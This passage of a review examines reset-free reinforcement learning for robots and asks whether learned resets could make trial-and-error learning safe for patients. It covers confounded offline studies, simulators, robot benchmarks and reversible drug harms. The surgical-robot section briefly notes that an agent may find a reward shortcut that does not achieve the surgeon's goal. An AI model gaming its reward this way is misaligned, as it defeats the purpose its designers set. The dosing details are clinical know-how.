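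The study derived a rule for starting vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients in California. In the records of 10,217 patients from other hospitals, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87%, while doctors had given it to 31%. The rule also tended to recommend starting vasopressin earlier than doctors did, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When a patient's care matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

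The OVISS design was stronger than the AI Clinician's in several ways. The agent made one yes-or-no decision at a time instead of choosing among 25 combinations, and the researchers tested the rule on three outside databases. They also tested for effects that should not exist, such as a link between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found none.

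The result is still an association, because doctors decided who received vasopressin and when. The records did not include the source of each infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Teams that start vasopressin promptly may also drain abscesses promptly. Their treatment would then match the rule more often, and their patients would survive more often, even if vasopressin did nothing. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring.

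The E-value, which measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result, was 1.46. This means that a factor associated with a roughly 46% difference in both the chance of matching the rule and the risk of death could explain it. Differences of that size are easy to imagine in intensive care.

The finding also depended on choices in the analysis. The data no longer ruled out a lack of benefit when the researchers used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 (odds ratio 0.91), used two-hour blocks, or gave all parts of the reward equal weight. Following the rule would mean giving vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients, and the study is too weak a basis for that. It does make a good case for testing earlier vasopressin in a randomised trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs before bedside use.

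### An improvement that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a false result can be. Rhee trained agents to choose drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. Even with only two decisions per patient and six treatments to choose from, importance weighting was useless because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or fewer than 100 patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

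By this method, the learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors'. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the evidence seemed overwhelming. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real improvement, was 0.0002. An approximate calculation gave an E-value of 18.4, so only an extremely strong hidden factor could have explained the result.

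The fault was in the reward, which depended mainly on how disabled each patient was three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). This score mostly reflects how bad the stroke was. Rhee trained a separate model to predict it from information available before treatment, then rewarded the agent only for the difference between the predicted and actual scores. For example, a patient predicted to score 4 who ends up at 3 has done better than expected, while one predicted to score 1 who ends up at 2 has done worse. The original reward would have rated the second patient's treatment more highly.

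With prognosis removed from both parts of the reward, the estimated improvement fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The same thing happened when Rhee used disability after a year instead of three months. Even an improvement of 0.0101 was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients. The E-value had not revealed this problem because it measures sensitivity to factors missing from the records, whereas stroke severity was in the records and had entered the calculation through the reward.

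Rhee's correction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by the study's own estimate. The hospitals followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little for an agent to improve. Offline learning could therefore still help patients, but the result shows that an apparent improvement can be false even with a large database, a tiny p-value and a reassuring E-value.

### Virtual patients

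A simulator allows resets, which patient records do not. The agent can give a virtual patient too much insulin, observe the result and start again with the same patient. This lets it learn from its own mistakes, including those that kill the virtual patient.

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, which has 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies do not produce insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin systems. In their version, an episode ended early if blood sugar fell below 10 or rose above 600 milligrams per decilitre, far outside the target range of 70 to 180. They trained three algorithms on data with the original timing, and two of them controlled blood sugar better than the policy that had produced the data.

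But virtual patients differ from real ones in ways that affect treatment. This simulator spaced decisions at random, whereas a nurse checks more often when a patient is getting worse. Meals are harder to model. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of systems that try to detect meals without the user reporting them. Real people vary in when, what and how much they eat, and they often guess wrong or forget when a device asks them to enter their carbohydrates.

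The systems took about 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal, and a late dose of insulin may not prevent the rise in blood sugar. A false alarm can push blood sugar too low by triggering insulin for a meal that nobody ate. Simulated tests generally reported more false alarms than tests on people, so a simulator's errors do not always make a system look better than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues note that much of the evidence still comes from simulations.

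Insulin treatment is relatively easy to simulate because scientists understand fairly well how insulin affects blood sugar. For sepsis, researchers have to build the simulator largely from hospital records. *EHR-MPC* (2026) describes a simulator trained on intensive-care records to predict how patients change from day to day. Researchers can then test different policies on the simulated patients, or "digital twins". This avoids the extreme weights of importance sampling, but the results depend on the model's accuracy. If sicker patients received fluids earlier and nobody recorded how sick they were, the twins will also tend to die after early fluids, and training an agent on them for longer won't reveal the error.

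*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses a simulated sepsis environment derived from the same Boston database as the AI Clinician. It warns that benchmark results, "including ours, are not clinical evidence", and that none of its policies is fit for clinical use.

### Practice tissue for surgical robots

A surgical robot can't undo a cut, but a program can restore simulated tissue instantly, and a technician can replace artificial tissue on a laboratory bench. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviews 220 studies of learning methods for such robots, most of them in simulation. The robots practised parts of operations, such as holding tissue out of the way, cutting it, or steering a thin wire through a blood vessel.

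Only seven studies measured the same task both in simulation and on a physical system. Success rates ranged from 10 percentage points higher on the physical system to 50 points higher in simulation. Positioning accuracy was much more consistent, with average errors that differed by at most 0.61 millimetres.

Soft tissue is difficult to simulate because it deforms in complicated ways and anatomy varies from person to person. The agent may also find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing what the surgeon wanted. A bench test with artificial tissue can reveal errors in the simulated mechanics, but ordinary artificial tissue does not bleed, become infected or heal badly. The reward for a clean cut covers only what someone can measure before the reset, so it misses complications that a patient may develop days later.

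According to Shahid and colleagues, fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests designed to meet regulations. They found no report of a robot using reinforcement learning to operate autonomously on a living person.

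## How well learned resets work on robot tasks

Robots are an easier test of learned resets than patients, because a dropped cube is rarely damaged and a person can put it back in seconds. If robots can't learn to reset themselves reliably, the same approach is unlikely to work in medicine. Tests should measure how well an agent copes when outside help is rare. Ordinary training includes a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to every few minutes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person could reasonably step in every few hours or days, which would mean one reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

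### Perturbations and chains of tasks

*Leave No Trace* and its predecessor trained the reset policy to return to a single kind of starting state. Zhu and colleagues argued in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that this was a mistake, because a robot that always starts from the same place may learn to succeed only from there. In one of their simulated tasks, a three-fingered hand had to move and turn a loose object. How well the hand learned depended heavily on which states the researchers had picked for the reset policy to return to, and it was often unclear which would work best.

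One method replaces the reset policy with a perturbation policy, which is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The forward policy tries to reach the goal, the perturbation policy then moves things somewhere new, and the next attempt starts from there. A real three-fingered hand learned this way to slide four beads along a rod into a target arrangement. After about 20 hours of unattended training, it succeeded in more than 80% of tests, compared with 10% for random movements. However, the rod kept the beads within reach, so the hand could undo almost any mistake.

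Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, studied a task that was harder to reset. A four-fingered hand on a robot arm had to turn an object in its palm, and early in training it often dropped the object. They divided the work into smaller tasks so that no single reset policy had to learn the whole recovery. The robot learned to push the object to the middle of the table, pick it up, flip it into the palm and turn it. Success at one task leaves the object where the next can begin, and after a drop the robot goes back to pushing.

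The robot trained for about 60 hours without human intervention and reached a success rate of about 70% at turning the object. In a separate experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall, with a success rate above 60%. In simulated tests, which included putting a light bulb into a lamp and a basketball through a hoop, agents with a single reset policy or perturbation policy never reached the later stages.

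This is strong evidence that a physical robot can learn by trial and error to set up its own next attempt. But people did much of the work in advance. They divided the problem into tasks, wrote the rules for switching between them, scripted the arm's movement during pick-up and installed a motion-capture system to track the object.

### A benchmark with few resets

Sharma and colleagues compared the competing methods on the same simulated tasks, with only one reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives their results for the three tasks scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The agents received a few demonstrations of these three tasks.

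| Training | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Few resets, standard method | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Few resets, learned reset | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Few resets, perturbation policy | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

On the mug and door tasks, a learned reset did at least as well as frequent external resets. It never inserted the peg, and it made no progress in a simulated kitchen where the robot had to operate several appliances and cabinets. Leave No Trace had solved a peg task, but its episodes started with the peg already in the hole.

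Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets help by keeping the agent close to the start and the goal. Without frequent resets, agents drifted away from both. The gripper in the mug task spent much of its time in the corners of the table, and a four-legged robot wandered far from the places it was supposed to reach.

### CRONOS: 16 tasks and two large models

The robots in these studies learned mostly from scratch. Many current robots start from a pre-trained vision-language-action model such as OpenVLA, which might need fewer resets because human demonstrations have given it some skill at handling objects before trial and error begins. Wu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with CRONOS, a set of 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks.

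CRONOS has four scenes, each with two objects and two receptacles, such as plates. The robot must put one object on one receptacle, which makes four possible tasks per scene. It has 80 steps for each task before it receives the next instruction. In ordinary training, the simulator rearranges the scene before every task, choosing from 16 fixed positions. In the harder conditions, it does this only after every 4 or 32 tasks, so an object the robot knocks aside stays there for the tasks that follow.

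Wu and colleagues trained OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and SpatialVLA, which has 4 billion. They then tested both on single tasks in freshly arranged scenes:

| Steps between resets | Tasks between resets | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 4 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 0% | 2% |

The tests began with tidy scenes, so the low scores reflect poor learning by the models, not harder tests. Even the longest interval was short compared with the 100,000 steps or more in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark.

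Returning only the arm to its usual pose between tasks needs no human help. It raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every 320 steps, and by 10 points with a reset every 2,560 steps. Wu and colleagues returned the arm between tasks in all their later experiments.

Even so, success during training peaked just after each reset and then declined as the objects scattered. Scheduling more of the resets early helped. SpatialVLA had a 40% success rate with resets every 320 steps for the first 600,000 steps and every 2,560 steps after that, compared with 14% with resets every 2,560 steps throughout.

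Forced resets helped much more. At the end of each task, a short program checked whether any object had fallen off the table or was out of reach and, if so, reset the scene immediately. This raised success from 14% to 64%, about the same as resetting before every task. The program might have done better simply because it reset more often, so Wu and colleagues also compared the methods with a limit of 1,000 resets each, and forced resets still did best. A person would need about two and a half hours to do 1,000 resets if each took 8.8 seconds, as on Telrandhe and Sharma's arm.

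The program read the exact position of every object from the simulator. A real robot would have to work out these positions from camera images, which is feasible in simple cases. Telrandhe and Sharma's system used a camera to detect when its one cube was neither on the marked part of the table nor in the tray, although they had to correct the detector three times before it was reliable.

### Why the learned reset did not help

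Wu and colleagues also gave SpatialVLA a learned reset based on Leave No Trace. The model alternated between an ordinary task and a reset task, such as putting the object back on the table. It also received a regular reset every 2,560 steps, and it did no better than with those regular resets alone. A version that also practised moving objects to new places, following Zhu and colleagues, failed to learn any of the tasks.

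Their explanation is that the reset is as hard to learn as the task. Putting an object back on the table is itself a pick-and-place task, so it takes about as much practice. The robot can also knock the object out of reach while practising the reset, and then it can learn neither skill. A learned reset is more useful when the task is much easier to undo than to do, as with pulling a peg out of a hole, or when the robot already knows how to undo it.

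However, this experiment tested only part of Leave No Trace. The version that Wu and colleagues describe alternates between the two tasks but has no early aborts, which might have kept more objects within reach. It also does not request a hard reset after the reset policy fails. Such requests could have cleared the unrecoverable scenes much as the forced resets did. The experiment is good evidence that practising a reset is not enough by itself, but it does not show how well the complete method would have worked.

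Telrandhe and Sharma's experiment gives some reason to doubt that counting failures is a good way to decide when to call for help. They compared a rule where their robot arm called for help only when the cube was out of reach with one where it also called after two failures in a row, much as Leave No Trace does after N failed resets. The second rule led to twice as many interventions per success and saved no robot time.

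Failures on this arm did not come in streaks. After the arm failed to place the cube in the tray, its next attempt succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 60% for all placing attempts. Two failures in a row were therefore usually bad luck rather than a sign that the arm was stuck. The test had only five sessions, so the difference in success rates between the rules could be due to chance. The policies were also not learning during the test. Still, the results of both this experiment and CRONOS favour checking directly whether the robot can reach the object.

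### The benefit of an untidy scene

There is a good argument for accepting some of the disorder. Wu and colleagues trained models with a reset every 320 steps or every 80 steps, then compared them on two kinds of layout not seen in training. In one kind, objects touched or overlapped, and in the other, the simulator dropped them onto the table at random.

| Model | Steps between resets | Overlapping objects | Cluttered table |
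|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80 | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| OpenVLA | 320 | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 80 | 55.2% | 51.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 320 | 64.3% | 55.0% |

The models trained with fewer resets did better in every case. Their advantage was larger when the robot had to complete four tasks in a row without a reset. On the second task, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained with fewer resets and 26% when trained with more. By the fourth task, training with fewer resets nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's.

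Sharma and colleagues had found a similar effect in their mug task. When they started the agents from random states instead of the usual ones, performance fell by 37.4% for the agent trained with frequent resets, 14.3% for the agent with a learned reset, and 2% for one that had practised from a planned series of starting states. These results support Zhu and colleagues' view that a robot should practise from many different states. This matters in homes, where a robot will rarely find everything in its usual place.

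However, the benefit in CRONOS came from a reset every four tasks, with the arm returned to its pose in between. This result does not show that a robot can do without resets, because an untidy scene is useful practice only while the objects are within reach.

A study of robot navigation found a similar balance. Simulated robots usually restart from a new point after every collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a robot continue after its first collision and reset it only after the second. It reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% fewer training steps than with a reset after every collision. But when they allowed up to 50 collisions, the robot did worse than with immediate resets, probably because it collected many nearly identical examples of being stuck.

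### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on physical robots are more encouraging than CRONOS. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it is supposed to learn. They therefore have an AI model choose the robot arm's next task based on the current state of the table, rather than have the arm restore a fixed starting state. The model works out which of eight tasks are possible and favours those at which the robot has recently done badly. The tasks form four pairs in which each task undoes the other, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off.

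The robot began with a pre-trained model and 50 demonstrations of each task. Reinforcement learning then raised its average success rate from 55% to 71.9% over five runs. During one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to restore the scene 30 times. The longest period without help was 48 minutes, much shorter than the hours or days that Sharma and colleagues had in mind.

In 21 of the 30 interventions, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, and in seven it could not separate objects that had become stuck together. Only two involved an object out of reach, so a check like the one in CRONOS would have missed the other 28. A more skilful robot could probably have recovered from many of them. Recognising that a robot is stuck thus requires knowing what it can do as well as where the objects are.

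The best evidence that a learned reset can be reliable comes from *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), a system that tests robot policies around the clock. People first spend less than two hours demonstrating about 100 resets, starting from the ends of both successful and failed attempts. A pre-trained model then learns to imitate them. After each reset, a classifier checks the camera image. If the reset failed, the system tries again, and it calls a person if the reset keeps failing. The system completed about 500 attempts a day with about three interventions.

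| Robot system | How it learned to restore the scene | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Trial and error on a planned chain of tasks | None in about 60 hours |
| Zhou and colleagues | Imitation of about 100 demonstrated resets | 3 in 24 hours, or 0.6 per 100 attempts |
| Fang and colleagues | Demonstrations, then trial and error | 30 in 6 hours, or 6.6 per 100 attempts |
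| Telrandhe and Sharma | Imitation of 76 demonstrations | 11 in 51 minutes, or 14 per 100 attempts |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods. Some of Zhou and colleagues' tests used a drawer, which cannot fall off the table, and Telrandhe and Sharma's count includes placing the cube at the start of a session. Zhou and colleagues' robot learned its reset entirely from people, and the policies it tested were fixed. Their result shows that a robot can reliably repeat a reset that people have taught it. It does not contradict CRONOS, because the robot there had to learn the reset by trial and error while still learning the task.

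Other recent systems avoid learning the reset. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, programmed the resets with feedback from people. The agents then improved the robots' policies without human help, reaching a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, with up to eight tries per attempt. The programmed reset could place the robot at the start of the hardest part of a task, for example just before it inserted a pin. This gave the robot some of the focused practice that Leave No Trace gets from early aborts.

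In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot protects a humanoid robot during training and resets it automatically. People still had to design the sequence of exercises, and the second robot is not strong enough to support a full-sized humanoid.

A robot can also need fewer resets because it needs less practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that average success on four fast tasks, including balancing a ball and kicking one in table soccer, rose from 42% to 97% after at most ten minutes of robot data per task, with no human intervention during training. The gain came from a more efficient way to improve a pre-trained model rather than from a learned reset. If ten minutes of practice is enough, it matters much less whether a person or the robot does the resetting.

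Even a perfect reset routine can't undo a physically irreversible change. One of Xiao and colleagues' tasks was to cut the end off a plastic zip tie. A robot can put the scissors back, but it can't rejoin the plastic, so it eventually needs a new zip tie to continue practising.

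## Which medical harms can be reversed, and for how long

Some changes in a patient's body are as permanent as the cut in Xiao and colleagues' zip tie, but many are not. Most drugs wear off, some have antidotes, and doctors can often correct abnormal blood levels. A learned reset could in principle work for harms like these. How much it could undo depends more on biology than on the learning method, because a reset policy can only choose among existing treatments.

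| Kind of harm | Example | What doctors can still do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect that wears off or has an antidote | Too much heparin | Neutralise the drug | Until serious bleeding starts |
| Effect reversible only within a time window | Blood sodium raised too fast | Lower it again | About 24 to 48 hours |
| Permanent loss of tissue or function | Brain cells deprived of blood | Save the cells that are still alive | Minutes to hours |
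| Death | | Nothing | None |

One mistake can cause several of these harms in turn. A heparin overdose is reversible, but the bleeding it causes may destroy brain tissue or kill the patient.

### What protamine does and does not undo

Heparin prevents blood clots, and too much of it causes bleeding. Its effect fades quickly. According to Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for heparin, doctors choosing how much antidote to give can assume that half of an injected heparin dose is gone after about half an hour. If a bleeding patient can't wait, doctors can inject protamine, a protein from fish sperm. Heparin is strongly acidic and protamine is strongly basic, so they form a stable salt that does not affect clotting. According to Fresenius Kabi's *FDA Label for Protamine Sulfate* (2024), the right dose neutralises heparin within five minutes.

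One milligram of protamine neutralises about 100 units of heparin. A patient who has just received 5,000 units by mistake would need 50 mg, the most that doctors should give in any ten minutes. Half an hour later, about 2,500 units remain and 25 mg may be enough. Protamine is itself a weak anticoagulant, so an overdose can cause more bleeding.

Some patients have bled between 30 minutes and 18 hours after heart surgery even though protamine, the antidote, had completely neutralised their heparin. Protamine also reverses only about 60% of the main effect of low-molecular-weight heparin, a longer-acting form of the drug, according to *Management of anticoagulant-related intracranial hemorrhage*. In rare cases, protamine causes a fatal allergic reaction or a collapse of the circulation that may be irreversible, so Fresenius Kabi advises doctors to give it only where they can treat shock immediately.

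Protamine acts on the heparin but does nothing about blood that has already escaped. In many parts of the body this matters little, because doctors can replace lost blood and bruises heal. But in the brain, escaping blood destroys tissue immediately. *Therapeutic strategies in intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that about 40% of patients with bleeding within the brain die within 30 days.

The damage also continues after the bleeding stops. *Iron-driven secondary injury after intracranial hemorrhage* explains that the pool of blood is most likely to grow in the first three hours and is generally stable after six. But as red blood cells break down, they release iron that injures the surrounding tissue. The iron peaks around the seventh day and stays high for at least two weeks. Protamine in the first few hours may keep the bleed from growing, but a week later the brain can still be suffering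 new damage even though the patient's clotting tests are normal.

### Insulin cannot be taken back

Insulin lowers blood sugar, and doctors have no antidote that neutralises it after an injection. Rapid-acting insulin typically works for three to five hours. A patient who has injected too much can eat sugar, or someone else can give glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release stored sugar. Both treatments raise blood sugar while the insulin continues to lower it.

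Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and injects five units too many. The patient will need about 50 grams of sugar to balance the error. The usual first treatment for low blood sugar is 15 to 20 grams, so the patient's reading may be normal after 15 minutes and dangerously low again an hour later. Glucagon, another treatment, is less effective if the liver has little sugar left, for example after a long fast or heavy drinking. Very low blood sugar can permanently damage the brain if it lasts too long.

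The same problem arises when an automatic insulin system wrongly detects a meal. The pump can stop delivering insulin, but it can't remove what it has already delivered.

### Blood sodium and the two-day window

Low blood sodium makes water move into brain cells, which swell. If the level stays low, the cells adapt by releasing salts and other dissolved substances, and the extra water leaves with them. If doctors then raise the sodium quickly, water leaves cells that are no longer swollen, and the cells cannot replace the lost substances fast enough to hold it. In rats, replacing them takes several days, according to *Acute and Chronic Hyponatremia*. The stress of losing water can destroy myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, especially in the brainstem. Patients with this condition, called osmotic demyelination, may lose the ability to speak, swallow or move.

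Doctors can't avoid the risk by leaving the sodium low, because low sodium can cause fatal brain swelling. For patients with severe symptoms, the Society for Endocrinology's *Emergency management of severe and moderately severely symptomatic hyponatraemia in adult patients* (2022) recommends raising sodium by 5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) in the first hour. The total rise should not exceed 10 mmol/L in the first 24 hours, or 8 mmol/L in each 24 hours after that. A patient who arrives with a level of 110 should therefore reach about 115 within an hour, but no more than 120 after one day and 128 after two, which is still below the normal minimum of about 135.

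If blood sodium rises too fast, doctors can lower it with a sugar solution and desmopressin, a drug that makes the kidneys retain water. According to *Adaptation of the Brain to Hyponatremia and Its Clinical Implications*, this helps if they do it within 24 to 48 hours of the excessive rise. Demyelination usually sets in after two to three days, and some patients improve before they deteriorate, so doctors have to act on a laboratory result while the patient may appear to be recovering. They have no established treatment once the damage has set in, though as many as half of patients still recover significantly.

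The sodium level alone doesn't show how dangerous a fast rise would be. *Treatment Guidelines for Hyponatremia* describes a survey of 56 patients with extremely low levels. None of the 18 whose sodium had fallen recently had complications, however fast doctors raised it. Of 28 whose sodium had been low for longer and then rose by more than 12 mmol/L in 24 hours, 14 had neurological complications. Doctors reported these cases in response to a letter, so the true rate may be lower than half. But the difference between the groups fits the biology, since brain cells that have not yet adapted to low sodium have lost little that they need to replace. An agent that saw only the current blood test could not tell the two groups apart.

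Stopping the treatment that caused a problem can cause further harm. Desmopressin sometimes lowers blood sodium too far. *Arginine Vasopressin Deficiency and Oxytocin Deficiency in the Endocrine Clinic* describes 13 patients with this problem whose doctors stopped the drug and gave concentrated salt solution. The patients' kidneys suddenly released the retained water, and their sodium rose by an average of 37 mmol/L in 48 hours, about twice the recommended limit. Three died and nine had permanent brain damage. Two other patients stayed on desmopressin while doctors raised their sodium slowly, and both recovered. Two patients are too few to prove that the second approach is better, but the mechanism is well understood.

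Researchers disagree about whether the limits are too strict. Demyelination is rare. NEJM Journal Watch describes a Swedish study in which 7 of 7,600 patients developed it, six of them from the half of patients whose sodium had risen by more than 8 mmol/L in 24 hours. *Use of the Desmopressin Clamp in Hyponatremia* (Phekoo and Sparks, 2025) discusses a larger study of 22,858 patients, where 7 of the 12 cases occurred without a rapid rise. However, only 17.7% of the patients had a rapid rise, so the risk works out at about 0.12% with one and 0.04% without.

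Correcting low sodium slowly may also cause harm. A meta-analysis linked it to more deaths in hospital. MIMS's *Faster sodium correction prevents 90-day death, delayed neurologic events in hyponatremia patients* (2026) describes a study of 21 Californian hospitals in which patients with faster correction were less likely to die or have delayed neurological problems within 90 days. The headline's "prevents" is too strong for a study of past records, because sodium may rise slowly in people with failing hearts or livers, who are more likely to die anyway. But if the link is causal, a rule designed to avoid one irreversible harm is causing a far more common one.

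### Lost brain cells and death

Brain cells store little energy, so they begin to fail within minutes when a clot blocks their blood supply. The cells at the centre of the affected area die first. Those around them can survive for some hours on a reduced supply from neighbouring vessels, and doctors can save many of them by dissolving or removing the clot.

The neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million neurons for every minute without treatment, or 57 million in half an hour. The rate varies greatly between patients. The lost tissue does not grow back, but many patients partly recover function because other parts of the brain take over some of its work.

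An agent that chooses doses of blood thinners can do irreversible harm by giving too much, which can cause bleeding in the brain, or too little, which can allow a clot to block an artery. Waiting is therefore not a safe default for this agent, though stopping might be for a robot arm.

Rescue may also be possible for a time before death. Resuscitation can sometimes restart a stopped heart, but without blood flow the brain soon suffers permanent damage. Whether the patient can be saved depends partly on how close the nearest defibrillator is, much as a fallen puck can be recovered only if someone is there to pick it up.

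### Andexanet: an antidote that caused clots

Apixaban and rivaroxaban are widely used pills that prevent clots by blocking factor Xa, a protein that blood needs to clot. Andexanet alfa is an antidote, a modified, inactive form of factor Xa. It acts as a decoy that the drugs attach to, leaving the patient's own factor Xa free to work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it accelerated approval in 2018 because it restored factor Xa activity in healthy volunteers, and required a randomised trial to test whether it helped patients.

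That trial, ANNEXA-I, enrolled 530 patients in 23 countries who had bleeding in or around the brain while taking a factor Xa blocker. About half received andexanet, and the others received usual care, which for most included a concentrate of clotting factors.

| Result | Andexanet | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median fall in the drug's measured effect | 94.5% | 26.9% |
| Bleeding under control after 12 hours | 67.0% | 53.1% |
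| Blood clot within 30 days | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Able to walk unaided after 30 days | 28.0% | 31.0% |
| Dead within 30 days | 27.8% | 25.5% |

For every 100 patients, andexanet controlled the bleeding in about 13 more and led to clots in about five more. Bleeding counted as controlled if the pool of blood had grown by no more than 35%, the patient had not become much worse, and doctors had not needed a rescue treatment. Treatment could therefore count as successful if it limited further damage, even if it repaired none of the damage the bleeding had already done.

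Two mechanisms could explain the clots. Most of the patients were taking a blood thinner because they had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots to form in the heart. Reversing the drug's effect brought that risk back. Levy and Shaw (2026) explain in *Targeted anticoagulant reversal, unintended consequences* that andexanet also blocks one of the body's natural ways of limiting clotting. Andexanet reverses the blood thinner for only three to four hours, but the increased tendency to clot can last longer.

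The antidote andexanet can also interfere with later treatment. Surgeons need heparin to stop blood from clotting in a heart-lung machine, and andexanet can make heparin ineffective. Levy and Shaw cite a review of 14 such cases. In about a third of them, blood clotted in the machine's reservoir.

ANNEXA-I leaves some doubt about whether andexanet's benefits outweigh its harms. *Anticoagulation Stewardship in the Era of Practice-Changing Evidence* points out that doctors knew which treatment each patient had received, which could have influenced their use of rescue treatments. The organisers stopped the trial early because andexanet had met the target for controlling bleeding. The trial was too small to determine the drug's effect on deaths, and its data are compatible with a range from 5 fewer to 10 more deaths per 100 patients.

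In its *Update on the Safety of Andexxa* (2025), the FDA judged that the risks of andexanet outweighed its benefits. It reported clots in 14.6% of patients given andexanet and 6.9% of those given usual care, both higher than in the published trial. The percentages imply that the FDA counted more clots among fewer patients, but in both sets of figures the risk with andexanet was roughly double that with usual care. The manufacturer, AstraZeneca, ended US sales in December 2025 and asked to withdraw the licence, citing commercial reasons.

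Andexanet remains available in Europe, where its brand name is Ondexxya. The European Medicines Agency's *Ondexxya* page still lists it as conditionally authorised, which means the company must provide more evidence. According to the British Society for Haematology's *Use of andexanet alfa*, it also remains authorised in the United Kingdom. Scotland's health service pays for its use in bleeding anywhere in the body, while guidance for the rest of the UK recommends it only for bleeding in the digestive tract.

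### A normal reading and a recovered patient

Andexanet first won approval because it removed nearly all of the blood thinner's measured effect, but ANNEXA-I did not show that it made patients more likely to survive or walk. The European Medicines Agency had noted that nobody had established this measurement as "a reliable measure for reduced bleeding". Levy and Shaw write that the blood thinner is only one contributor to the bleeding, so reversing it does not ensure that the bleeding stops.

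Timing probably explains part of the gap. Patients typically entered the trial about three and a half hours after their symptoms began. By then, the bleeding had destroyed some brain tissue, and the period when it was most likely to spread had largely passed.

A smaller gap of this kind appears with protamine. Doctors often give it after a procedure that treats atrial fibrillation by destroying small areas of heart tissue through a tube in a blood vessel. *Impact of prophylactic protamine administration following atrial fibrillation ablation* cites a randomised trial in which protamine stopped bleeding at the entry point sooner and let patients get up earlier, but the trial did not show that it reduced complications there.

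A reset policy would be vulnerable to this error because it learns from whatever its designers measure. Suppose designers scored an antidote by the share of the blood thinner's effect it removed, and kept Eysenbach and colleagues' cut-off of 0.7 for a successful reset. The typical andexanet patient would score about 0.95 and count as reset, even after a stroke. The designers could instead score whether the patient can walk after 30 days, but that result would come long after the hours in which a reversal could help.

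## Why resetting does not make learning safe for patients

Eysenbach and colleagues designed Leave No Trace for robots and did not propose trying it on patients. But some medical tasks look suited to it, especially giving a drug that has an antidote. For example, an agent could in principle learn one policy for giving heparin and another for reversing it with protamine.

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, imagined a heparin pump that keeps learning while it treats people. The pump varies the dose to test whether it can better control the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot in a laboratory test. Challen and colleagues feared that the pump might try dangerously large doses because they change the aPTT quickly, and asked how to decide which doses it may explore.

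They described the danger as theoretical, and researchers studying heparin dosing have largely avoided it by training agents on records. The study behind their scenario used records from 4,470 intensive-care patients, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019). *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (2024) also describes an agent that learned offline.

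Leave No Trace suggests an answer to their question, which is to let the pump try any dose whose effects it predicts it can reverse. This depends on several assumptions that are roughly true of a puck on a table but not of a patient.

### The next patient is the reset

When a Leave No Trace agent is stuck, a person puts the puck back, but no one can return a patient to the state they were in before a brain haemorrhage.

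Medical studies still divide their data into episodes, usually one per patient. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), an episode is one stay in intensive care, with a decision every four hours. In Rhee's stroke study, an episode runs from one patient's acute phase to discharge. When the episode ends, the program moves on to another patient.

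Admitting a new patient is a good reset for the learner. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted a reset policy whose final states have the same distribution as the starting states. New patients meet this standard automatically because their conditions at admission are the starting states.

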